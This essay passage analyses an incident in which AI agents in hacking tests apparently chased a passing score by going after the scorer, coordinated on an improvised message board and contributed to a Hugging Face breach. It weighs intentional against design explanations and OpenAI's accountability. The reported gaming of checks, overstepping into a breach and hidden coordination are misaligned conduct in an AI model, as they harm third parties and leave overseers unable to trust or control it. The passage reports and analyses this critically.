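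*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer 2026), an essay with Nobel Suhendra, instead describes language models as "plot extenders", which carry forward whatever story the preceding text has begun and can't step back and see that the plan has become absurd. This description resembles the role-play account of chatbots. It fits the agents' refusal to give up on impossible tasks and the effect of better opening instructions. It is less helpful with the details, because many plots could continue from "your task is impossible", including one in which the agent reports that the task is broken. To explain why this plot led to the scorer, we again need to know what the agents believed about the scorer.

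### Who answers for the agents

Even an accurate description of what the agents wanted can leave out most of what OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. By OpenAI's account, agents were using an improvised message board in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. In late June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI took the affected system offline on 5 July after an outage, made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests two days later. A new message board appeared the next day.

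Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'*, argues that people overlook such facts when they use only the intentional stance. He was responding to Joshua Rothman's question in *The New Yorker* about which stance we should use to explain these models. Salvaggio often finds it useful to ask what a model is trying to do, but he objects to what he calls the radical version of the stance, which rejects explanations from design as outdated. He thinks this version suits the industry because it shifts accountability from the machine's designers to the machine, and regulators' attention from the company to the product. Another article, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, made the point in its headline, which blamed the breach on human decisions, not rogue AI.

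Goedecke finds this puzzling. If a group of overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, nobody would need to deny that interns have minds before blaming the company. He is right that whether the agents have minds and whether the company is to blame are logically separate questions. But the comparison is limited, because interns who broke the law would share the blame, and we could punish them or ask them to explain. If we treat the agents as culprits in the same way, we assign some of the blame to something that can't bear it.

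Salvaggio's charge is better understood as being about attention, as METR's investigation illustrates. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid anything. They left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate and how well OpenAI responded. METR states these limits openly, but a reader who saw only the answers would learn a lot about the agents' motives and very little about OpenAI's decisions.

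Design language doesn't guarantee accountability either. OpenAI itself gave the design explanation, and in its report it also blamed "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". A company can avoid responsibility by citing a list of technical causes as easily as by blaming a rogue machine. Salvaggio himself faults a strict design stance for treating models as completely predictable, or for dismissing their output as meaningless when it can set off real actions. He says designers don't control every output, but they do set the range of outputs and the conditions under which a model may act.

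The intentional stance can even strengthen a case against a developer. If its staff know that a model will seek a passing score by any route it can find, they can foresee what may happen when they give it an impossible task, plenty of time and a weak barrier. Dijkstra complained that the word "bug" hid the programmer's part in the mistake. Saying that the agents wanted a passing score doesn't hide anyone's part, as long as someone also asks why they wanted it.

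### When the description is worth using

In McDermott's test, we replace a mental word with a meaningless label, such as G0034, and see what we can still say about the thing it named. If G0034 replaces the agents' "belief" about the scorer, we can still say that they got it from their instructions, that it kept them from handing in the answer and that correcting it should have changed what they did. We can say hardly anything about G0034 when it replaces their "excitement", so we can drop that word.

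A researcher who attributes a goal or belief to a system should also say in advance what the system would do if it had a different one. The claim that the agents wanted to understand the scorer is more useful with the table of changed circumstances, because someone with access to a similar model could then find out if the claim is wrong. The description "human-like" can't be tested this way until somebody specifies which human trait is meant and what would count as evidence against it.

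We should compare the intentional explanation with the best design explanation. Saying that the agents were only predicting words doesn't tell us what they would do next. OpenAI's explanation, which cites rewarded cheating and impossible tasks, is a serious alternative. A developer planning the next training run should prefer it, because it is more useful for predicting how often the behaviour will occur and for reducing it. But an investigator who wants to know why the agents ignored the answers they already had should attribute a belief to them.

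Quotations from a model's reasoning shouldn't be the only evidence for an argument. They are useful for suggesting what the model may be trying to do, but anyone with 1,300 long transcripts can find a line to support almost any story. Counts from a random sample are better evidence, particularly if people check some of them by hand.

Anyone who uses the intentional stance in an accident report should identify who supplied each mental state they attribute to a machine. The agents wanted a passing score because OpenAI's training had rewarded high scores, including some that models earned by cheating. They believed there would be a check because their instructions threatened one. They had days to act on that belief because OpenAI had given them a very large allowance for reasoning, and they could reach each other because OpenAI had connected them all to the same service.
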